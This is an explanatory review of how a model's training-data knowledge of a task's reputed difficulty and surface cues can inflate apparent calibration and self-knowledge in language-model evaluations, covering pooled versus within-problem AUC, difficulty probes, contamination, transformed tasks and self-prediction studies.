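# Training-data knowledge of task difficulty as a confound in language-model evaluations, and the controls for it

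## What the confound is and what the three controls do

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers who test such models often also ask the model how sure it is of its answer, measure how long it reasons, or let it decline to answer. Suppose a model states 99% confidence on the sum 17 + 25 and 40% on a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and then gets the sum right and the olympiad problem wrong. The lower figure may reflect how poorly the model's own attempt at the olympiad problem went. But the training text also contains many remarks that olympiad problems are hard, and a model that had learned from those remarks could have produced the same two figures without any access to how its own attempt was going.

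A confound is a rival cause that produces the result an experimenter wants to credit to something else. Training-data knowledge of task difficulty is one, and it matters in practice because developers rely on models' confidence. They send a question to whichever model is most confident, let a model decline to answer when it is unsure, or weight several models' votes by their confidence. Moran and Whiting (2026) point out in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* that all these uses assume a model's stated confidence is informative about its own capability on the question. A model that only repeats a task's reputation for difficulty will appear self-aware on a mixture of easy and hard topics, but its confidence will be useless within any one topic.

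### Human difficulty and model difficulty

Difficulty-sensitive behaviour is any behaviour that changes with how hard a task is, such as how confident a model says it is, how long it reasons, and whether it declines the task, delegates it or chooses another. The term doesn't specify what causes the change or for whom the task is hard.

Human difficulty is how hard a task is for people, and researchers measure it from success rates or ratings. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which draws on Korea's national college entrance examination, uses the error rate on each item among test-takers nationwide. Model difficulty is how hard a task is for a given model. It is measured from the model's success rate over repeated attempts, because a single right or wrong answer is a poor estimate of that rate.

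Difficulty for people and difficulty for models agree only moderately. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, gave eight models 500 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks with human difficulty labels, and scored each problem by the share of models that failed it. The rank correlation between these scores and the human labels was 0.354 on one benchmark and 0.535 on the other. The scores average over eight models, so any one model could agree with the labels more or less closely. Evaluators can use the problems on which the two measures differ to help identify the source of a model's confidence. When a problem is hard for people and easy for the model, confidence that follows the human label probably comes from text about the problem, while confidence that follows the model's own success rate is harder to explain that way.

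### Where the behaviour can come from

Prior difficulty knowledge is what a model knows from training, before it attempts a task, about how hard that kind of task is. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) uses an example to distinguish this knowledge from introspection. A model correctly reports, "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication." If its training included many corrections of its multiplication, another model could reach the same conclusion from those corrections, so the report is not evidence that the model has access to its own workings. The report could be introspective if the training included no such corrections.

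A surface cue is a feature of the wording, such as length, topic or jargon, that correlates with difficulty. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, treats such cues as a rival explanation and controls for topic, question length and the share of non-alphabetic characters, along with human difficulty ratings. Surface cues can predict accuracy quite well. In *KCSAT-ML*, when models reasoned at length, the length of the problem statement was the next-best predictor of accuracy after the cohort's error rate. A model that simply lowered its confidence as prompts grew longer would therefore often be right to do so. Surface cues overlap with prior knowledge of difficulty, since jargon signals difficulty only to a reader who has seen it in hard problems before. In practice, an experimenter can edit prompts to remove differences in length, but editing doesn't remove the model's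 prior knowledge of difficulty if the kind of task is still recognisable.

The remaining source is the model's own processing. Its probabilities may split evenly between two candidate answers, repeated attempts may disagree, or its working may fail to reach an answer. Evaluators hope to find this source because it could give the model privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer of the same input lacks. Under Binder and colleagues' test, a model has introspective access to a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same query, does not.

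A model can also get a signal from an attempt by solving the problem openly. Moran and Whiting asked models whether they could solve a mathematics problem and found that reasoning models often solved it on the spot, then reported how that had gone. This was a failure for their purposes, because they wanted models to assess themselves without using the skill, but for this confound it counts as a signal from the attempt. The timing of the question matters for the same reason. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) elicits confidence both before and after reasoning, and only the later figure can draw on the written working. The earlier figure could still come from any of the sources above, including some internal trace of whether the answer is there, so asking early does not isolate prior knowledge.

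The path from reputation and wording to a misleading correlation is short:

```
kind of task --> model's rate of success --> right or wrong answer
kind of task --> reputation in training text --> stated confidence
kind of task --> length, topic, jargon --> stated confidence
```

The kind of task affects both the model's attempt and its stated confidence, so the two correlate even though the attempt does not affect the confidence. An evaluator who sees only the correlation can easily conclude that the model's confidence is based on its attempt.

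Moran and Whiting's main result suggests that much of what models report about their confidence comes from a question's reputation for difficulty or from surface cues. They collected yes-or-no confidence judgements from 20 models on six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely shared one scale of difficulty and differed in where along it they stopped saying yes. In six of seven pairings of a model with a benchmark, the average judgement of all the models predicted the model's correct answers better than its own judgement sampled 20 times. The seventh was practically a tie. Averaging over many models cancels idiosyncratic errors, which explains part of the advantage. Still, a strong private signal should have given the model's own judgement a lead, and no such lead appeared. The result doesn't separate reputation from surface cues, because the 20 models were trained on much the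 same text and given the same prompts.

### Two families of questions

A small calculation shows how good the confounded score can look. A model gets 90 of 100 school sums and 30 of 100 olympiad problems right. It states 90% confidence on every sum and 30% on every olympiad problem, based only on which family the problem belongs to.

The model is perfectly calibrated because 90% of the answers on which it states 90% are right, as are 30% of those on which it states 30%. Its AUC is also high. AUC is the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With 120 successes and 80 failures, there are 9,600 success-failure pairs to compare.

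| Success from | Failure from | Pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | Olympiad | 6,300 | 1 |
| Sums | Sums | 900 | ½ |
| Olympiad | Olympiad | 2,100 | ½ |
| Olympiad | Sums | 300 | 0 |

The credit totals 7,800 out of 9,600, for an AUC of 0.81. Within either family, however, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5, and the model's predictions do not distinguish the ten sums it will miss from the rest.

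Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the general relation as a weighted average:

AUC(pooled) = λ × AUC(within) + (1 − λ) × AUC(between)

Here λ is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same group. In the example, λ is 3,000 / 9,600, or 0.31, the within-family AUC is 0.5 and the between-family AUC is 0.95. In Bulut's case, each group consists of a model's repeated attempts at one problem. Any score that depends only on the problem has a within-problem AUC of exactly 0.5, because it gives every attempt at that problem the same value. If the model attempts each problem only once, as in most benchmarks, λ is zero. The pooled AUC then compares only attempts at different problems, so however high it is, it cannot by itself show that anything in the attempt mattered.

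Suppose the experimenter prints a heading over each question, either "school arithmetic" or "olympiad", after shuffling the 200 headings, and the model's confidence follows the heading. Provided that the headings don't alter the answers, they are unrelated to which answers are right, so the expected AUC falls to 0.5. A single shuffle will usually give an AUC within about 0.04 of that. Calibration also collapses, because about 60% of answers are right under either heading. Confidence based on the model's attempts at the questions would keep its AUC. The headings need to be shuffled question by question. If the experimenter instead tosses one coin to decide whether the two families of questions swap names, the AUC of any one run is either 0.81 or 0.19, and only the average over many runs is 0.5.

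Real data behave much like the example. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (EsfandyariDoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two programming tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each, succeeding nine times on one and once on the other. Using each task's failure rate as the prediction for all its runs gives an AUC for predicting failure of 0.900 when the tasks are pooled and 0.500 within each task. In the paper's full collections of runs, more than 99.93% of the pairs of runs used to compute the pooled AUC come from different combinations of model and task. Bulut rebuilt a published kind of probe (a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations) and used it to predict success from the first four tokens of an answer. The AUC was 0.849 pooled across problems and 0.496 within problems.

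Not every signal vanishes in this way. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports that a measure based on the gap between a model's leading token scores had an AUC of 0.801 across different questions and 0.583 within the same question, which is weak but above chance. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) had eight models rate their confidence on questions about famous and obscure entities. Confidence correlated with fame at 0.305 across both groups, but at −0.005 among the obscure entities. The models gave high ratings to the famous group and middling ones to the obscure group, but the ratings did not track fame within either group. Confidence on the obscure items still correlated, at 0.134, with whether the model had known the fact beforehand. This correlation explains about 2% of the variance, and neither fame nor membership in the obscure group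 accounts for it.

Within-question comparison can also be too strict because it can miss real self-knowledge. A model might correctly sense that a particular problem is beyond it on every attempt, but this would score 0.5 within the problem, just as knowing the problem's reputation for difficulty would. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) uses a less strict control. It compares attempts at different questions, matched by how many of three other models had solved them. With difficulty controlled this way, its estimate, which draws on a record of the model's earlier attempts, still ranked attempts well above chance, though its lead over the model's stated confidence shrank from 0.08 to 0.05. The remaining signal includes how hard a question is for this particular model, which an evaluator of self-knowledge wants to keep.

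### Contamination, and knowledge that needs no leak

Training data is contaminated when it contains test items, near-copies of them, or many examples of the same task. These forms of contamination help the model in different ways, and all of them are distinct from information about how hard the task is reputed to be.

Verbatim contamination means the test item itself is in the training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found at least 49.5% of the test set of the logic-puzzle benchmark ZebraLogic in a dataset used to train the open model Olmo 3, whose developers have since corrected this. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained models from scratch on text containing varying numbers of copies of a mathematics test set and found that scores improved sharply at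 around 100 copies.

A near-copy of a test item keeps the substance but changes the words. Spiesberger and colleagues found that near-copies are widespread in the Olmo 3 data. They define a semantic duplicate as a training example that shares a test item's logical core, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds fragments of solutions and records of discussions, which can point towards an answer even when no copy of the question remains.

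Task contamination is a broader category that covers any training data containing examples of the task, even if none is a test item (Li and Flanigan, 2023, *Task Contamination*). Li and Flanigan compared 12 models on 16 classification datasets and found that the models beat a trivial baseline more often on datasets released before their training data were collected. Newer datasets might be harder, so they removed known hard ones and checked that a separately trained model showed no decline over time. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a model that has seen 3 similar questions may have to reason through the fourth, while after 10,000 it can complete a familiar pattern.

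A model can learn a task's reputation without seeing any test items. A newspaper article about how few contestants solved the last olympiad problem contains neither the problem nor its solution, so a filter for leaked items would not target it. Contamination mostly changes how often the model succeeds, whereas knowledge of a task's reputation changes what the model says or does about its chances. These effects can go in opposite directions. A leaked olympiad problem may be easy for the model but still be known as hard, and a model that relies on that reputation will be underconfident. A test set free of leaked items can therefore still have the full confound.

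### Transformed tasks, held-out generators, randomised labels

A transformed task is a known task whose wording, names, numbers or rules have been changed so that recalling the original is not enough to solve it. If the new rules make a hard-looking problem easy, the task's reputation no longer matches its model difficulty, and the evaluator can see which one the model's behaviour follows. A light rewording does much less, because a river-crossing puzzle with new animals is still recognisable. The evaluator must also measure model difficulty again on the transformed task, because the success rate on the original can't be assumed to hold. Bao and colleagues show one problem that the model Qwen3-8B solved in its original form. Across seven rewordings that kept the meaning, including a dialogue, a table of options and a Chinese translation, it gave the right answer twice and the same wrong answer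 three times, and twice gave no answer that the researchers' software could read.

A held-out generator is a program that produces tasks of a kind absent from the model's training data, with a setting that controls difficulty. For example, an experimenter might invent a grid game and let the setting fix the size of the grid. The training data then contains no answers to recall and no discussion of how hard the game is. The model may still have learned that large puzzles are harder than small ones, and a larger grid usually makes the prompt longer, so the experimenter has to vary length and difficulty separately. If a game merely seems obscure, it is also hard to establish that the training data doesn't include it. Li and Flanigan warn that failing to find examples of a task is not evidence that there are none, because format and wording vary too much. "Held out" is often used in a weaker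 sense. Binder and colleagues keep six datasets out of their fine-tuning, a second round of training after the main one. This guards against memorisation in that round, but the main round may well have included similar material.

Randomised labels are names, answer symbols, outcomes or difficulty ratings that the experimenter assigns by chance, so that prior knowledge cannot predict them. Each breaks a different link:

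- **Names.** The experimenter shuffles the titles of task families, as in the example above, or replaces them with invented words. Behaviour that depended on the title then loses its connection with success.
- **Answer symbols.** *Empowering Smaller Models* (2025), which tests models on Ukrainian examination tasks, shuffles the numbers, letters and texts of the answers. A memorised "C" is then worth no more than a guess.
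- **Outcomes.** The experimenter hands out rewards, or feedback of "right" and "wrong", by lot. If behaviour changes in the same way as under true feedback, the information in the feedback was not the reason.
- **Difficulty ratings.** Half the tasks carry the tag "hard" and half "easy", regardless of their content. Behaviour that follows the tag is following what the prompt states, and cannot count as evidence about the attempt.

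Researchers also use arbitrary labels with probes, to see how much a probe can learn that is unrelated to the property of interest. Moran and Whiting instead shuffle judgements they have already recorded. This shows how much agreement chance alone would produce, but it doesn't remove the influence of prior knowledge, because the models made those judgements after seeing the original questions. To remove a cue, the experimenter has to randomise it before giving the model the prompt. Even then, the control changes only the label. If an olympiad inequality is labelled "school arithmetic", a model trained on enough olympiad papers can still recognise it from the problem itself.

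## Difficulty ratings read from activations and task descriptions

Prior knowledge of difficulty can explain a model's behaviour only if models have such knowledge. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, looked for it inside 60 models. They gave each model a problem and, before it wrote anything, recorded its activations, the numbers that each layer computes at each token. They then trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict the problem's difficulty rating. They used 500 problems from each problem set, training the probe on 80% of them and having it rank the rest, and repeated this five times with a different fifth held out each time. They measured how well the probe's ranking matched the ratings by rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is exactly right and 0 if it is unrelated to the ratings.

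The best probes reached 0.88 on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), 0.81 on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces, and 0.58 on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. Lugoloobi and Russell selected the best layer and token position for each model, which slightly inflates all three figures.

The ratings have different origins. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, assembled them from whatever records existed. For the AMC set, which also includes problems from two harder competitions, they used the percentage of students who solved each problem. For Codeforces they used contestants' submissions and contestants' own ratings. GSM8K had no human record, so they used the answers of thousands of language models on a public leaderboard. They converted the AMC and GSM8K records into ratings with item response theory, whose simplest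 form is

P(solves) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the ability of the student or model and β is the difficulty of the problem. When the two are equal, the chance of success is one half.

Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode human-rated difficulty better than difficulty for models. If so, the confound becomes more plausible, because a model that encodes human ratings could base its confidence on them. But their comparison varies both the dataset and the source of the ratings, and the GSM8K ratings reflect other models' performance, which may differ from how hard the problems are for the model being probed.

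### Other reasons for the gap

Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that ratings derived from models are noisy because models' performance on mathematics varies so much. But averaging over thousands of models should remove most of the random error. A more likely problem is that the average reflects leaderboard models that don't resemble the probed model.

GSM8K probably also covers a narrower range of difficulty, since all of it is school arithmetic. A narrower range lowers the correlation even if the probe is equally accurate on each problem. If we treat the figures as ordinary correlations, the spread the probe explains is 1.85 times the spread of its errors at 0.88 (0.88 / √(1 − 0.88²)) and 0.71 times at 0.58. If the errors were equally large on both sets, a range of difficulty on GSM8K 38% as wide as the other set's would be enough to lower the correlation from 0.88 to 0.58.

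The internet is another possible source of difficulty ratings. The mathematics competitions publish the share of students who solved each problem, and an AMC paper runs roughly from easy to hard, so a model that has memorised a problem's number already has a crude rating. Codeforces displays a difficulty rating for its old problems. People have had much less reason to discuss which GSM8K problems are hard. The AMC set also mixes competitions of different levels, so a probe that only detected which competition a problem came from would order many pairs correctly, as the family name did for the sums and olympiad problems above.

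The results for small models fit these explanations. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model reached 0.84 on the AMC set, against 0.88 for the best 70-billion-parameter model. Models that far apart in size usually differ greatly in how many competition problems they can solve, so the signal the probe reads seems to depend little on whether the model can solve the problem.

### Two ratings for the same problems

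Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, avoided changing datasets by keeping the AMC set with its human ratings and measuring each model's own success rate on the same problems. They used 50 attempts per problem for the Qwen models and five for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort. They also trained a baseline on word frequencies alone, giving rare words more weight. The table gives rank correlations.

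| Model | Human rating, probe | Human rating, words | Own success, probe | Own success, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The human rating is still easier to read, so the switch to GSM8K can't be the whole explanation. Noise can't fully explain the gap either, at least for the Qwen models. If a model's true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sampling error from 50 attempts would cap the correlation at about 0.98, far above 0.64. Five attempts would cap it at about 0.85, so noise may account for some of the shortfall in GPT-OSS-20B. The drop in that model's correlation from low to high reasoning may also be partly due to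 ties, because when a model solves more problems on every attempt, fewer problems can be ranked by success rate.

The word-frequency columns weaken the original conclusion more. A baseline with no access to any model's activations scores at least 0.72 on the human rating. Like the probes, it does worse on the models' own success, and its gap between the two ratings, 0.25 to 0.49, is wider than the probes' gap in every row. A problem's vocabulary apparently reflects its difficulty for students more than its difficulty for a particular model. This difference between the ratings would make human difficulty easier to read from almost any representation of the text, whether or not the model represents it as difficulty.

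The activations hold some information specific to the model. At every reasoning level, the probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did. As reasoning increased, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the human ratings fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. However, the model reasoned at greater length on problems that are harder for people, even when it solved them reliably. The confound would produce this pattern, but problems that are hard for people may simply take more steps to write out.

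None of this tests whether published ratings help the probe, because the AMC problems are old and public. Researchers could test this with a competition held after the models' training data ended. They would collect the organisers' solve rates and have each model attempt every problem at least 50 times. They would then train the probes on older competitions and test them within the new one, alongside the word-frequency baseline. If the human-rating probe relied on remembered ratings, its performance would fall towards that baseline on the new problems.

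The effect of GSM8K's narrow difficulty range needs a separate test, which would be fairly cheap. A few hundred students could each solve a handful of GSM8K problems, which would give that set human ratings too. If a probe for those ratings also reached only about 0.6, the cause would be the narrow range or some other property of the dataset, and the source of the ratings would matter little.

### Changing the model or its activations

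Lugoloobi and Russell also followed their probes through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,890 problems, and its accuracy on a 500-problem test rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. They fitted new probes at every step. Probes for the AMC ratings held steady or improved, while those for the GSM8K ratings lost up to half their score in the early and middle layers. After they subtracted a linear trend over training, steps with better AMC probes had higher test accuracy, and steps with better GSM8K probes had slightly lower accuracy. They take this as a sign that human difficulty is a stable signal that training amplifies.

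This result is weak evidence for that claim. It comes from one run of one small model, and neighbouring steps share nearly all their training, so the reported significance is overstated. The GSM8K ratings also stayed fixed while the model changed. If the model increasingly differed from the leaderboard models in which problems it found hard, the same decline would appear even if its activations tracked its own difficulty perfectly. Distinguishing the two explanations would require measuring the model's own success on GSM8K again at each step and fitting a probe to that.

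The steering experiment added multiples of the probe's direction to the same model's activations while it wrote. Steering towards "easy" raised accuracy at all levels of difficulty, most clearly at the largest multiple. Steering towards "hard" mostly lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems. In the paper's example, the unsteered model repeats a single word until it reaches the length limit, whereas the model steered towards "easy" writes some code and gives the correct answer, 64. Steering towards "easy" typically produced shorter text and more code, so it may have helped by breaking repetition loops or prompting the model to write code, without changing perceived difficulty. Steering along random directions of the same length would show how much of the gain any disturbance can produce.

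Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, tried to find which parts of the network represent difficulty. They trained a probe on mathematics problems from the DeepMath collection, whose difficulty labels they describe as human annotations. They then tested each attention head in the last layer (a unit that gathers information from earlier tokens) by silencing the others and measuring the difference between the probe's readings on hard and easy problems. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, four heads responded mainly to easy problems and four others to hard ones. In a related model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the four "easy" heads responded mainly to hard problems instead. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed no clear pattern.

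Turning the "hard" heads up and the "easy" heads down raised the probe's average reading on level-3 problems from 2.7 to 3.8. But Lee and colleagues had used the probe to choose those heads, so some change was almost guaranteed. They repeated the test with separate data and a new probe, and the results were mixed. When they pushed hard problems towards "easy" in the DeepSeek-trained model, the chosen heads lowered the reading by 0.653 and random heads by only 0.073. In Qwen, random heads lowered it more than the chosen heads did, by 0.370 against 0.135. In the other direction, the chosen heads moved Qwen's reading slightly the wrong way and barely changed Llama's.

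A less prominent result in the same paper is more relevant to the confound. The probe's readings had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.87 with the difficulty labels in the three models. After Lee and colleagues controlled for the problem's topic, the length of the prompt and the entropy of the model's first token (how widely it spreads probability over possible next words), the correlation fell to 0.10 for Qwen, 0.29 for Llama and 0.43 for the DeepSeek-trained model. Entropy reflects the model's own processing, so surface cues may not account for the whole drop. Still, most of the apparent difficulty signal overlaps with quantities much simpler than a judgement of difficulty. The readings also stayed roughly level while Qwen worked through a problem and fell only at the end of its response, which suggests that they depend more on the problem than on how the attempt is going.

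### Forecasts from a description

A probe shows that activations contain information that correlates with a rating, but not that the model can use that information. Because a probe may exploit patterns the model doesn't use, researchers also try probes on arbitrary labels. Asking a model to forecast scores tests more directly whether it can use what it knows about difficulty. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, asked models to predict a benchmark score from a written description of the test, without showing them any questions. A model that succeeds must be using knowledge about kinds of task, since it hasn't attempted the questions.

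Park and colleagues' collection, PRECOG, pairs 767 task descriptions with published scores, mostly from 2023 and 2024. They removed dataset names and results from the descriptions, but in an audit GPT-5's ordinary web search still found identifiable source papers for about 70% of the datasets. Park and colleagues therefore built a search tool that blocked each record's own sources. With that tool, GPT-5 missed the true score by 14.0 points on average, on a scale of 0 to 100, and its forecasts correlated with the scores at 0.73. Without any search, the figures were 14.7 and 0.69. Always guessing the overall average gave an error of 21.4, so most of the useful information was already in the model or in the description.

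Blocking the sources does not exclude results that GPT-5 had read in training, so Park and colleagues collected 79 results from papers released in September 2025 and had GPT-5 make its forecasts before search engines could index the papers. The average error was again 14.0, against 25.5 for guessing the average, and the correlation was 0.78. Leaked scores can hardly explain this accuracy. GPT-5 with search also did better than seven researchers in the field on 140 records, with an average error of 12.3 against their 19.6.

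Redaction can't easily remove hints about the results from the field for features that bear on difficulty, because each description draws these features from papers whose authors knew the results. The printed example, which describes a test on choosing a method for solving differential equations, mentions large coefficients "that can mislead solver selection". A forecaster who reads that can guess that models were misled. For this test, GPT-5 predicted 32% and the true figure was 21.7%.

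Even so, PRECOG is good evidence that a strong model has prior knowledge of difficulty and can use it. However, that knowledge concerns whole benchmarks, and the scores in the main collection came from earlier models such as GPT-4. Predicting which tasks within a benchmark are harder is much more difficult. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, took 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through tools, for instance by editing code or using websites. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 497 agents and tried to predict it from information available before any agent ran. The predictions correlated with difficulty at 0.399 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmarks, and at 0.225 on a benchmark the predictor had never seen. Text length alone gave a correlation of about 0.1 in both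 cases.

These figures describe how tasks are ordered within a benchmark. They come from a simple regression rather than from asking a strong model, so the contrast with PRECOG may understate how much can be known about single tasks. "Without rollouts" is also slightly generous. No agent runs the task, but the predictor uses features of a reasoning trace of up to 4,000 tokens that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about it, and a trace that long may contain the start of a solution.

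Krsteski and Meyer warn that differences in agent ability can raise AUC, as pooling easy and hard tasks can. When many agents attempt many tasks, a prediction for one attempt combines the agent's ability with the task's difficulty. They gave every task the same difficulty, which removed all information about tasks, and the AUC was still 0.715 because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty raised the AUC to 0.806, even though these averages cannot rank tasks within a benchmark. The true difficulty estimates reached 0.937.

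Large errors by such a predictor could help an evaluator find tasks whose apparent difficulty differs from their difficulty for models. If agents find a task much easier than its description suggests, for example, they may have seen it in training. Krsteski and Meyer describe two tasks that fit this pattern, though two examples prove little. Agents solved one programming task, which OpenAI had flagged as contaminated, 71.8% of the time, and it was 0.56 standard deviations easier than predicted. Another, which OpenAI had flagged for leaving out necessary information, was 1.41 standard deviations harder than predicted.

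### Asking models for ratings

Language models' estimates of how hard exam questions are for students correlated only weakly with real results in one study. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models questions from a medical licensing examination, a Cambridge English reading test and the two parts of the SAT, the American college admission test. The models saw the correct answers and estimated how difficult the questions would be for students. The rank correlation between these estimates and results from real test-takers averaged 0.28, ranging from 0.13 on the medical questions to 0.41 on SAT mathematics. Newer models weren't reliably better; GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44 and GPT-5 averaged 0.34.

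The models agreed with one another more than with the students, and the stronger models agreed most. This agreement could come from shared training text or from similar responses to the wording, as could the shared scale of confidence that Moran and Whiting found.

Probes reach 0.85, far above stated ratings, but the two were tested on different exams. A probe is also trained on hundreds or thousands of rated problems, from which it learns which features go with difficulty for students. A model answering a plain question gets no such training. The word-frequency baseline was trained the same way as the probe and reached 0.72 without a language model. A probe can therefore score well even if the model has no usable knowledge of how students fare. Models can also estimate difficulty better than their ordinary stated ratings suggest. When Li and colleagues averaged models' ordinary estimates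 with those they gave while playing weak, average and strong students, the mean correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.35. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, in *Take Out Your Calculators*, likewise find that models are poor at judging the difficulty of mathematics questions directly, but report promising results from having them act out a whole classroom.

Li and colleagues then checked whether a model's difficulty ratings predicted its own mistakes. On average, the ratings were barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.56. The best model, GPT-5, reached 0.67. Li and colleagues call this a lack of introspection, which is too strong, because they had asked the models how hard the questions were for students and had shown them the answers. A model could know its own weaknesses well and still give these ratings. The best models also made few mistakes to predict. GPT-5 answered 97.6% of the 1,338 SAT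 reading and writing questions correctly, which leaves about 32 errors. The result does show that a model's estimate of how hard a question is for people can be nearly useless for predicting its own failures, so confidence based on that estimate would predict them poorly too. A test of introspection would have to hide the answer and ask the model how likely it is to get the question right.

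## Predicting correct answers from the question alone

A model's predictions of how students will do measure its self-knowledge only indirectly. A more direct method is to give the model a question and have it predict, before it writes anything, whether its own answer will be correct. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) popularized this method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, whose title states their conclusion. Binder and colleagues cite the paper as one of several studies offering some evidence that this skill generalizes to questions unlike those used in training.

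These predictions have the same confound as stated confidence, because some questions are easy for nearly every model, such as naming the capital of France, and others are hard for most, such as naming the second-largest town of a remote province. Researchers can test for this by comparing how well a model predicts its own mistakes with how well it predicts another model's. If it had only learned which questions language models tend to miss, it would predict both about equally well.

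### Self-prediction and cross-prediction

Binder and colleagues used that comparison to test for introspection. They fine-tuned one model on examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same examples. Both then predicted how the first model would respond to new prompts.

The models predicted simple properties of a short reply, such as its second character or whether a number in it was even. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own replies correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the difference can't come from one model being stronger overall. With extra training, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%, still below Llama's 48.5% on itself.

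The difficulty of a prompt has little to do with the second character of the reply, so this result largely avoids the confound. For the same reason, it is weak evidence about correctness. Whether an answer is correct depends on facts outside the model, and models trained on similar text tend to learn the same facts. Binder and colleagues report that Kadavath's group compared self-prediction with cross-prediction for correctness, in models of roughly GPT-3's ability, and found mixed but generally positive results.

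On some tasks, models have no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. When Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether Llama would give in to a user's hint or challenge, Llama scored 74.5% and GPT-4o scored 76.5%. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of comparison in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, on whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on records of themselves and of each other, and each model's behaviour was predicted as well by the other model as by itself. A self-advantage on one task therefore doesn't imply one on another, so studies need to test separately whether models have one in predicting correctness.

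### Shortcuts in the question

Some features of a question predict whether a model will answer it correctly, without any information about the model's state. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several, including the topic and the type of question. Topic matters because a model may be strong in science and weak in history. As for question type, Llama-3-8B got 73% of yes-or-no questions right on the Mintaka dataset but only 40% of those with a numerical answer.

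Faulty answer keys create a less obvious shortcut. In the dataset ParaRel, the only accepted answer to a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. If many questions about people's fields have incomplete keys, a predictor can learn that answers to this type of question are usually marked wrong. Its score improves even though it has learned nothing about the model's knowledge.

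Seo and colleagues estimate the combined effect of such shortcuts with a measure they call the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE. They first train a predictor of Llama's correctness on Llama's own activations. They then train another on the output of sBERT, a text-encoding model with 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to know many of the facts. AQE is the score of the sBERT predictor, and the remainder is their estimate of self-awareness:

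self-awareness ≈ AUC(Llama's activations) − AQE

The table shows two of their datasets. ParaRel has short factual answers, and Explain requires longer descriptions. In the "new topics" versions, the test questions come from topics that were not in the predictor's training data.

| Dataset | Llama's activations | sBERT (AQE) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar topics | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.06 |
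| ParaRel, new topics | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.13 |
| Explain, familiar topics | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.15 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.07 |

On familiar ParaRel topics, the sBERT predictor achieves 84% of the lead over chance achieved with Llama's activations. An evaluator who saw only the 0.888 score from Llama's activations would badly overestimate Llama's self-knowledge. The sBERT predictor also stays above chance on new topics, so some links between a question's features and success evidently transfer. This weakens Binder and colleagues' suggestion that transfer to very different questions is evidence of introspection, because they assume such links are unlikely to transfer.

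The subtraction is only a rough guide. A model as small as sBERT may miss features of the question that a larger outside model would detect, such as how famous a person is, and the formula then counts those features as self-awareness. The formula can also underestimate self-awareness when Llama's failures to recall facts correlate with the topic, because it counts everything the two share as an effect of the topic. This may partly explain why the difference on ParaRel doubles when the topics change.

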